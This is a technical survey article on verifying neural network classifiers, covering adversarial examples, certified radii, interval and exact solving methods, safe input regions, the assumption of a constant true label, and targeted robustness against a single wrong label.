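# Safe Regions and Targeted Robustness: Guarantees for a Classifier over Whole Input Regions

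## Classifiers, adversarial examples and certificates around single points

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove what a trained network does on every input in some set, including untested inputs. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or sensor readings into classes. The usual proof covers a small neighbourhood of one known input, but more ambitious proofs cover a whole region. In a safe region, the network provably gives every input its correct class. A targeted guarantee is weaker and rules out only one particular wrong class. Both use the definitions and proof methods that researchers developed for single inputs.

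### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier receives its input as a vector x of n numbers. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a score for each class from this vector, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If several classes tie for the highest score, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) chooses the one that comes first in the numbering. Many networks end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a proof about labels can ignore it. A margin is the score of the expected label minus the score of another label. If every margin is positive, the network outputs the expected label.

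Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants (together, an affine step), then applies an activation function to each resulting number. Most of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, a property that the exact methods described later depend on.

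*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an ordinary input with a deliberately chosen change, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. The paper also reported that examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed these errors to how close to linear the networks are. In a weighted sum, for example, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by 0.01 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of inputs, that can be a large change even though no single shift is visible. Theoretical work on adversarial examples continues, recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

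An untargeted attack looks for any nearby input that gets a wrong label, while a targeted attack looks for one that gets a specific wrong label t, chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the successful input closest to the original. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so they reported results for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. For a defender, ruling out one wrong label is easier than ruling out all of them.

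### Distances and balls

"Nearby" needs a measure. Write v = x′ − x for the change from the original input x to the altered input x′. Three distances cover most of the literature:

- L1: |v₁| + … + |vₙ|, the total change over all coordinates.
- L2: √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ (L-infinity): the largest of |v₁|, …, |vₙ|, the biggest change to any one coordinate.

All inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around x. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. In n dimensions, the L∞ ball is a box in which each coordinate can differ from that of x by up to ε, independently of the others.

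The choice of distance makes a large difference in high dimensions. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4. Turning one black pixel fully white gives a distance of 1 in all three. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the distance is specified. Carlini and Wagner add that no distance perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, so a ball only approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, note that L1 and L∞ are common because linear inequalities describe their balls, which suits the solvers.

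### The point-wise certificate

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the classifier ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is whichever distance one has chosen. A proof of this statement is a point-wise certificate, and ε is its certified radius. If ε is a certified radius then so is every smaller number. The upper limit is the distance from x to the nearest place where the label changes, and most methods certify something short of it.

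This definition does not use the true label. As Brau and colleagues point out, if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong all around x. The standard metric, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius.

A successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust in a ball, because it finds an input there with a different label. A failed attack shows only that one search procedure, with one starting point and one limit on steps, found no such input. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, an attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, since the label can change at that distance and possibly a smaller one, while a proof gives a lower bound.

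Carlini and Wagner's case study shows that a network can resist existing attacks and still have adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote three new attacks, which found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Strong attacks can also miss adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran projected gradient descent, a standard strong attack, on a handwritten eight with an L∞ radius of 0.1. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still labelled the worst image found as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found an image in the same ball that the network labelled "two".

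A certificate applies to every point in the ball, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it holds only for the function that the verifier analysed. That function usually uses exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their numbers, as George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) stress in *TorchLean*.

### From infinitely many inputs to a finite check

A ball contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one and calculates with sets instead. The simplest method computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on the values each neuron can take over the ball.

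If an affine step computes a neuron's value as w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + b, and each zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lower bound comes from setting zᵢ to lᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and to uᵢ where it is negative. The upper bound comes from the opposite choices. Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form that is faster to compute. They store each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r, then compute the new centre as Wμ + b and the new half-width as |W|r, where W is the weight matrix and |W| contains the absolute values of its entries. ReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

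A small network from *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 1). The score of class A is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, and the score of class B is −h₁ + h₂ + 2. At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the label is B. Does the label stay B within distance 1 of 0, and within the larger interval from −1 to 2?

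| Quantity | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 2] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x − 1 | [−2, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| h₁ | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| 2x + 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 5] |
| h₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 5] |
| Score of A | [1, 4] | [1, 8] |
| Score of B | [2, 5] | [1, 7] |
| Margin of B over A, from the two score intervals | [−2, 4] | [−7, 6] |
| Margin of B over A, simplified first to 1 − 3h₁ | [1, 1] | [−2, 1] |

The last two rows differ because intervals don't record how quantities vary together. Both scores contain h₂, so they rise and fall at the same time, but the two score intervals allow A to be at its highest while B is at its lowest, which never happens. Subtracting the scores algebraically *before* applying the interval rule cancels h₂ and shows that the margin is exactly 1 on the whole of [−1, 1], which is a certificate of radius 1 at x = 0. Gowal and colleagues do the same in large networks by folding the last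 affine layer into the margin.

On [−1, 2] the margin's lower bound is −2, so the method does not prove that the label is B throughout. The label is A at x = 2, where the scores are 8 for A and 6 for B. But a negative lower bound alone does not show that the label differs from B somewhere. In the first column, the bound from the score intervals was also −2, even though the label was B throughout.

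Brau and colleagues concentrate on a certificate that takes even less computation. If we know a limit on how fast the scores can change (a Lipschitz constant), the margin at x divided by that rate is a safe distance. For L2, with a constant L for the whole vector of scores, the certified radius is the margin over the runner-up divided by √2·L. In the small network, the margin 1 − 3h₁ never falls faster than 3 per unit of x, so a margin of 1 at x = 0 certifies a radius of 1/3. The label in fact holds at every distance below 4/3, so the certificate is correct but covers only a quarter of that distance.

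### Exact solving and what it costs

One way to tighten loose bounds is to split the region. Suppose a verifier uses only the score intervals, so its lower bound on the margin over [−1, 1] is −2, which is too low to prove anything. Halving the interval three times gives eight pieces of width 0.25. Within each piece, h₂ varies by at most 0.5 and the lower bound on the margin is at least 0.5, so the eight proofs together cover the whole interval. Anderson and colleagues' program works this way. It looks for a counterexample, then for a proof, and if it finds neither, it splits the region in two and repeats both steps on each half.

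Exact methods split on the ReLUs, treating each one as either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is zero). Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine function on the inputs that fit the choice, so searching those inputs for a counterexample is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. In the example on [−1, 2], if h₁ is off, the margin is 1 and there is no counterexample. If h₁ is on, then x ≥ 1 and the margin is 4 − 3x, which is zero or less for x ≥ 4/3, so every x from 4/3 to 2 is a counterexample. Mixed-integer programming encodes the choice for each ReLU as a variable a that is 0 or 1. A ReLU with input z and output y then satisfies z = y − s, with 0 ≤ y ≤ M·a and 0 ≤ s ≤ M·(1 − a), where M is a number larger than |z| can get on the region (interval bounds supply one). Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, treat the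 choice as a logical "or" between sets of linear constraints. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built such a solver, *Reluplex*, which allows ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time and splits on a ReLU only when necessary.

Each ReLU is either on or off, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues worked on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. In practice, most of these can be ruled out early. In the example, h₁ is off on the whole of [−1, 1], so only its off state needs checking. The worst case is still hard, because deciding whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output satisfying others is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a correct answer of "yes" has a short proof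 that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Katz and colleagues announced this result, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and closed them. The original proof relied on guessing an input and checking it, but didn't show that a suitable input can be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves a linear program. They also showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, but becomes easy if the number of ReLUs is capped. Certification is the complementary problem of deciding whether *all* inputs in a set behave as required, and it is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves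 this with one hidden layer for any input set that contains an open set. Certification therefore remains hard in the worst case for a ball of any fixed radius, though smaller balls may well be easier in practice.

Verifiers are therefore either complete or incomplete. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Every method in their survey is sound, and without soundness a certificate would guarantee nothing. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown" or reports a false violation, so given enough time it decides every case. An incomplete one, such as plain interval propagation, may return "unknown" for a region on which the property holds.

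How much an incomplete method loses depends partly on the network. Interval bounds on an ordinarily trained network are often too loose to use. Gowal and colleagues made the bounds tight by including them in the training objective. On handwritten digits at an L∞ radius of 0.1, this reduced the share of test images without a proof of the correct label from a previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. They computed the 2.23% figure with a mixed-integer solver, limited to ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a looser linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable, so some images in that count may have been robust.

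## What makes an input region safe

The proof methods described so far, including interval bounds, linear programs and ReLU splitting, work as well on a box or polytope with no known input at its centre as they do on a ball. The difficulty is defining "correct" for such a region. A ball around a test image at least has a labelled centre, whereas a general region contains infinitely many inputs that nobody has labelled.

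Write f(x) for the network's label, as before, and c(x) for the true label, the class that x ought to receive whatever the network outputs. A region R is safe for label l if

f(x) = l and c(x) = l for every x in R.

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find such regions automatically. The published version (2018) describes them as regions in which the network is guaranteed to classify all inputs correctly. If only the first equation holds throughout R, the region is label-constant, meaning that the network gives all its inputs the same label, right or wrong.

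The small network from the previous section labels every x below 4/3 as B, and interval bounds proved this for [−1, 1]. Suppose the true class is B up to x = 0.5 and A beyond that. Then [−1, 1] is label-constant but not safe, because the network mislabels every input between 0.5 and 1. The interval [−1, 0.5] is safe for B. If the true class were B everywhere, [−1, 1] would also be safe, but the proof for it would be the same.

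### What the verifier proves

Anderson and colleagues write a verification problem as a pair (I, K), where I is the region and K is the class that all its inputs should receive. The user chooses K, and the verifier checks only the network's scores. Because the verifier never uses c, even a complete verifier with unlimited time can't establish the second equation.

*DeepSafe* blurs the distinction between an input's true label and the label the network gives it. Gopinath and colleagues search a region for an input where some other label scores at least as high as l. If none exists, they conclude that label(x) = l throughout the region. But in their notation label(x) is the true label, and the network's label is F(x). The search proves only that F(x) = l throughout the region, and that the true label is also l remains an assumption.

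*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of "adversarial example" by what they compare with the network's label at the altered input x′.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | If a region around x contains no such x′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The region is label-constant |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The network gives every input the true label of x |
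| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The network is correct on every input |

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the network misclassifies x′. For example, suppose the true label of a two-bit input is 1 exactly when both bits are 1, and a network computes this rule perfectly. Changing (1, 1) to (0, 1) changes the network's label from 1 to 0. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as an adversarial example, although the network never makes an error. All the definitions agree if the network is right at x and every nearby input has the same true label as x, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity".

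The error-region definition is hard to use in experiments. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead because altered inputs usually come without labels. Recent papers often assume truth proximity without stating it. For example, *Robust Privacy* (2026) says that a certificate of unchanged prediction rules out adversarial examples in the neighbourhood, which follows only if the true label is also unchanged there. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) words this more carefully, stating that a sound certificate ensures that the classifier is stable within the ball.

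### The assumption of a constant true label

Gopinath and colleagues state the missing condition as their Hypothesis 1. For a region with centre cen, radius r and label l, it reads

‖x − cen‖ ≤ r implies label(x) = l.

They support it by building each region around a cluster of labelled inputs that all belong to one class.

Certified accuracy depends on the same hypothesis. Suppose a test image x has human label y, and the network labels it correctly with a certificate of radius ε. Then f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball. These answers are all correct only if c(x′) = y throughout the ball, which is Hypothesis 1 with centre x, radius ε and label y. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, identify this as the assumption behind the standard definition. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling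 Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, since it compares the network's answer at the altered input with the true label of the original. A safe region without a test image at its centre therefore needs the same kind of assumption, though possibly over a much larger set.

In some tasks, a formula gives the correct output for any input. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a problem where the correct output is proportional to the input's component along one fixed direction. Any change at right angles to that direction leaves the correct output unchanged, so this does not have to be assumed. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that an edit to a small network removes one skill and preserves another throughout a region. They can prove this because the skills have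 a decidable specification, meaning that a program can work out the right answer for any input. They warn that real harmful capabilities may have no such specification.

When no formula defines the correct answer, someone has to specify it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes as input a list of edits that preserve a text's meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and a list of edits that change it, such as adding a negation. The certificate then checks distances between the vectors that represent the edited texts. If a supposed synonym changes the meaning, the arithmetic is still valid but the conclusion about meaning is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues had domain experts confirm the aircraft regions that the verifier had passed.

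A specification may also allow more than one answer. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car that must never confuse red and green traffic lights, in either direction, but might be allowed to label a green light yellow. If A(x) is the set of acceptable labels for x, the specification requires f(x) to belong to A(x), and for a green light A(x) contains green and yellow. A region can satisfy this without being label-constant, because the network may switch between green and yellow inside it. The verifier must show that at every input in the region the green score or the yellow score is higher than the red score, though which of them is higher than red can vary between inputs. With these three classes, this means ruling out only the label red, as a targeted safe region does for a single wrong label.

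### Subsets, unions and convex hulls

Let S be the set of all inputs x with f(x) = l and c(x) = l. A region is safe for l exactly when it lies inside S. Two properties follow at once:

- Every subset of a safe region is safe, because it also lies inside S.
- A union of regions that are safe for the same label l is safe for l, because each of them lies inside S. This holds for any number of regions, even infinitely many.

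Uddin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for claims about a network's output. The same argument works for claims that also involve the true label, because these too are conditions on each input separately.

The union property, applied to the network's label, lets Anderson and colleagues' verifier combine its proofs for the pieces of a split region. The subset property lets an engineer discard physically impossible inputs from a verified region without running the verifier again. The union property holds only when the regions are safe for the same label. If one region is safe for "two" and another for "eight", the network classifies their union correctly, but the union is not safe for either label.

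The convex hull of two safe regions is not always safe. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains both regions, so it includes every point on a straight line from one to the other, and such a line can pass through a different class. This can happen in a small network for XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, like the one Anderson and colleagues use.

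Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let the true class be 1 when exactly one of them is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and h = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1). The network gives class 1 a score of h and class 0 a score of 1 − h. As s grows from 0 to 2, h rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

Two regions can each be safe for class 0 while their convex hull is not. An example is the square with both coordinates between 0 and 0.2 and the square with both between 0.8 and 1. In the first square s is at most 0.4, and in the second it is at least 1.6, so h is at most 0.4 in both. The network therefore outputs class 0, which is also the true class, and both squares are safe for class 0. But their convex hull contains (0.6, 0.4), which is halfway between (0.2, 0) in the first square and (1, 0.8) in the second. There s = 1 and h = 1, so the network correctly outputs class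 1, and the hull fails both conditions for class 0. One large box around several verified regions therefore needs a new proof about the network and a new argument about the true labels.

### Hard cases for the definition

A region in which handwritten digits change gradually from a 1 into a 7 is not safe for any label, because the correct label changes inside it. If the network classifies these digits correctly, a verifier checking that every input in the region is classified as 1 will return a 7 as a counterexample, even though it is not an error. If the verifier proves the property, the network is wrong about every 7 in the region. Gopinath and colleagues shrink each region to try to avoid boundaries between correct labels, and they leave it to a user or domain expert to decide whether a counterexample is a real error.

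Two overlapping regions with different expected labels cannot both be safe, because the network assigns only one label to each input they share. At least one of the two safety proofs must therefore fail. A successful proof for the other region doesn't show that its expected label is correct, because the network may misclassify inputs in the overlap. Shrinking the regions can separate them, but it leaves some inputs in neither.

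A digit classifier must output a digit even for an image of random static, and a verifier might well prove that it labels an entire box of static "eight". Tramèr and colleagues handle such inputs by adding a "garbage class" to the possible true labels. The true label of static is then not a digit, so the box is label-constant but not safe. Muthukumar and colleagues instead specify a domain of valid inputs and require nothing of the classifier outside it. A box containing only static would then satisfy the requirement trivially, because it contains no valid inputs. Anyone using a region guarantee needs to know which convention it follows.

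The most troublesome regions are those where the network and the labelled data agree on a label that is wrong for some of the inputs, because nothing warns the user of the error. Gopinath and colleagues call these "invalid safety regions" and attribute them to unrepresentative training data. If all the labelled examples in a region belong to class l, but an unsampled corner of it belongs to another class, the verifier finds no counterexample and the data contain no contradiction. The risk increases when the labels come from the network. When no training data are available, Gopinath and colleagues' fallback is to generate random inputs, label them with the network and cluster the results. The user must then check the labels, since the network's agreement with its own labels is no evidence that they are correct.

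### When the true class changes and the network's label does not

These failures also occur in standard test sets. Tramèr and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one, as an altered input that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified input and keeps the network's label but has a different true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported an earlier experiment that made small changes to 100 handwritten digits. For 48 of them, at least 70% of human judges agreed on a new label.

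Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment to networks with certificates. They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. For each of 100 random test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, then used the closest match as a guide for altering the original. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the distance limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label different from the original.

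| Alteration | Share of images that people relabelled |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Automated, L∞ radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, L∞ radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ radius 0.4 | 88% |

A published network had a proof that its accuracy on test digits was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. A network that never changed its answer would have scored almost exactly the same, since the judges had kept the original label on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but the assumption that a digit stays the same digit throughout a ball of radius 0.4 was false.

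That radius is very large. At 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no network could have certificates for two images of different classes. At 0.4, two images of different classes can both have certificates only if they differ by more than 0.8 in at least one pixel. Images of handwritten digits often differ this much because their pixels are mostly near black or white.

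Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how a network can keep its label over such distances and still score well on the test set. In the model, the sign of a feature x₁ determines the true class, and x₁ is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset its sign almost always matches that of x₁. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is therefore accurate on the dataset and keeps its label under any change of up to 0.99 per coordinate, even though a change of slightly more than 0.5 to x₁ can reverse the true class. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature in MNIST, because it helps to predict the digit 8 there but presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

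Later work supports the finding but also shows that the problem is hard to correct. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a small network on 100 of the handmade images from Tramèr and colleagues. After ordinary training, it agreed with the human labels on 80.0% of them. After training against ordinary adversarial examples, agreement fell to 57.9%, while accuracy under ordinary attack rose from zero to 88.9%. Training on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples gave 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under attack. The trade-off is clear, though the percentages are rough because there were only 100 test images of each kind.

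Rauter and colleagues also found that the automated program often mislabelled the altered images. When they retrained the ordinary network with those labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten human participants, it fell only to 95.0%. So even for handwritten digits, the program was not a reliable substitute for people in recognising a change of class.

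The problem also occurs at standard radii. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at its standard L∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. A strong attack caused the paper's best network to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid.

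In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same choice, which was counted as wrong. The rest showed no clear object. If human judgement defines the true class, the network was right about the first group, and a certificate at 8/255 for any of those images would have guaranteed an error. The study was small, and its raters were not independent of the research. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues' results are good reason to doubt that the true label is constant even in balls of a size researchers routinely use.

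### Smaller regions and regions defined by meaning

One reply is to choose smaller regions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image in several datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. Except for a few very noisy examples, these distances exceeded the radii commonly used in attacks. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times the usual radius. These distances seem to leave plenty of room for a ball in which the class never changes.

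But these are distances between collected images, while the second condition concerns every *possible* input. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large dataset of that kind might not contain their altered images. The photographs that misled Bartoldson and colleagues' raters were also within a standard radius. Wide gaps in the data make the problem easier to miss, because a network can extend a label too far into a gap without misclassifying any test image.

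Outside image recognition, there may be no gaps between classes. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels. In the worst of these, eliminating all such pairs required removing 32% of the examples.

Shrinking a region may remove inputs that belong to another class, and by the subset property it can never make a safe region unsafe. However, a smaller region covers fewer inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and two alterations of equal L∞ size. One leaves it recognisable as a rose hip, and the other turns it into something else. Any L∞ ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the harmless alteration also includes the one that changes the class.

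They therefore change the region's shape as well as its size. Call a direction u from x unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class, and let g(u) be the distance at which that first happens. The threat of a change δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

(the distance δ moves along u) / g(u),

with movement away from u counting as zero. If x + δ has a different true label, then δ itself points in an unsafe direction and is at least as long as g in that direction, so its threat is at least 1. Every change with a threat below 1 must therefore preserve the class. The region can extend a long way in harmless directions and stop short in dangerous ones.

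This would satisfy the second condition by construction, but computing g exactly requires the true labels, which we lack. Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimate the unsafe directions from training examples of other classes. Their experiments on a large photograph collection indicate that the resulting regions include heavy blur, noise and compression but exclude changes that alter the class. This is a clear improvement on a ball for describing which changes matter, but it does not prove that c(x) = l, because a class boundary may lie in a direction with no training examples.

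Regions built from a generator, a program that produces images with chosen properties, have a similar weakness. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies classifiers against changes made through a generator, such as changes to an object's geometry. It measures how often the classifier's intermediate concepts change, but this measure includes both cases where the generator really changed the concept and cases where the classifier was oversensitive.

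Suppose we had a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is at least as hard as solving the original classification problem, because with one labelled example of each class, we could classify any new input correctly by finding the nearest example. A single safe region needs only a condition that is sufficient for one class over a limited set of inputs. An expert or a formula can sometimes provide such a condition even when nobody can define a distance that works everywhere.

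## Targeted robustness against one wrong label

In a region where handwritten digits change gradually from a 1 into a 7, no single label is correct throughout, but "0" is wrong everywhere. A proof that the network never outputs "0" there would be useful. Ruling out a wrong label t this way requires only that c(x) ≠ t for every x in the region, which is a weaker assumption than a safe region needs. People can often be sure of it even when they disagree about the correct label.

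A targeted guarantee is also a fallback for a network that fails the full safety test. Gopinath and colleagues introduced targeted robustness because they thought full safety might be too strong a requirement for many networks.

### The output form and the pairwise form

Let R be a region, l its expected label and t the target label, and write sₖ(x) for the score of label k at x. Researchers use "targeted robustness" for two different statements:

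- Output form: f(x) ≠ t for every x in R.
- Pairwise form: sₗ(x) > sₜ(x) for every x in R.

The pairwise form implies the output form. The network outputs a label with the highest score, so if l scores higher than t at x, the network does not output t there. The reverse implication fails because a third label can outscore both. If the expected label l scores 1, the target t scores 2 and a third label k scores 3, the network outputs k rather than t, even though t outscores l. The output form therefore holds at this input without the pairwise form.

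When we rule out *every* wrong label, the two forms are equivalent except for ties. Suppose the output form holds for every t other than l. Then l is the only label left, so f(x) = l throughout R, and no other label scores higher than l anywhere in R. This is the pairwise form for every t, except that another label may tie with l at inputs where the tie rule picks l. Conversely, the pairwise form for every t implies the output form for every t, as before.

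Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the output form. They call a network j-robust around an input if no input in the ball gets the label j, and they note that a network is robust there exactly when it is j-robust for every label j except the one it gives the centre. Gopinath and colleagues also define targeted robustness by the network's output. But their solver searches for an input x in the region with

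sₜ(x) ≥ sₗ(x).

If the solver proves that no such input exists, the pairwise form holds and therefore so does the output form, so Gopinath and colleagues' positive results are correct under either definition. If the solver finds such an input, it refutes only the pairwise form, because the network may give that input a third label or, in a tie, the expected one, rather than t. Gopinath and colleagues note that the target need not have the highest score at the counterexample. Ties aside, the counterexample still shows that the region is not safe for l.

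A solver can test the output form directly by searching for an input where t scores at least as high as every other label. This only adds linear conditions on the scores, which mixed-integer and SMT solvers already accept. The test is harder for methods that compute bounds, because the label that beats t may change from one part of the region to another.

The output condition does not depend on the expected label, so targeted safe regions can be combined even when their expected labels differ. If the network never outputs "5" in a region of twos and never outputs it in a region of eights, then it never outputs "5" in their union, even though that union is not safe for any label.

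### An example with three labels

Suppose a traffic-light classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1. It scores green as 1 − x, yellow as x and red as x − 0.3, and the correct label is green for every x.

| Interval | Labels the network outputs | Does green outscore red throughout? | Does the network ever output red? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 0.4] | Green | Yes, by at least 0.5 | No |
| [0, 0.6] | Green and yellow | Yes, by at least 0.1 | No |
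| [0, 1] | Green and yellow | No | No |

On [0, 0.4], green scores at least 0.6 and yellow at most 0.4, with red lower still, so the interval is safe. On [0, 0.6], yellow scores highest whenever x is above 0.5, so the interval is not safe. But red scores at most 0.3 there and green at least 0.4, so the pairwise form holds for red.

The two forms give different results on [0, 1]. Green's score minus red's is 1.3 − 2x, so red scores higher than green when x > 0.65. Gopinath and colleagues' query could therefore return x = 0.8 as a counterexample, where green scores 0.2, yellow 0.8 and red 0.5. But the network labels this input yellow, and it never outputs red because yellow always scores 0.3 more than red.

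A verifier can prove this by comparing the yellow and red scores, but bounding each score separately is not enough. Over [0, 1], yellow lies between 0 and 1 and red between −0.3 and 0.7, so the lower bound on yellow minus red is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, which leaves open the possibility that red scores higher. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them gives x − (x − 0.3) = 0.3, so yellow scores higher than red over the whole interval.

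Splitting the interval also works. On a piece that starts at a and has width w, yellow scores at least a and red scores at most a + w − 0.3, so yellow's score minus red's is at least 0.3 − w. With four equal pieces, w is 0.25 and this lower bound is 0.05 on every piece. Three equal pieces are too few, because w would be about 0.33 and the bound would be negative.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of splitting for networks that multiply intermediate values together instead of applying an activation function. For each wrong label, its program looks for the smallest margin over a box. It adds a term to the margin that is never positive inside the box and makes the sum convex. Gradient descent can then find the minimum of the sum, which is a lower bound on the margin. Like Anderson and colleagues' verifier,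 the program also searches for counterexamples and halves the box if neither search is conclusive.

A different approach is to state in advance which labels the network may confuse. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines one version, affinity robustness, in which the user lists sets of labels that may border on one another, such as {green, yellow}. The network satisfies the condition in a ball if, for some k, its k highest-scoring labels are the same throughout the ball as at the centre, in any order, and all belong to a single one of the user's sets.

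In the traffic-light example, green and yellow are the top two labels everywhere on [0, 0.6], so the condition holds. It fails on [0, 1] because the top two labels are yellow and red above 0.65. Affinity robustness is stricter than the output form because both permitted labels must rank above red, even though only one of them can be the output.

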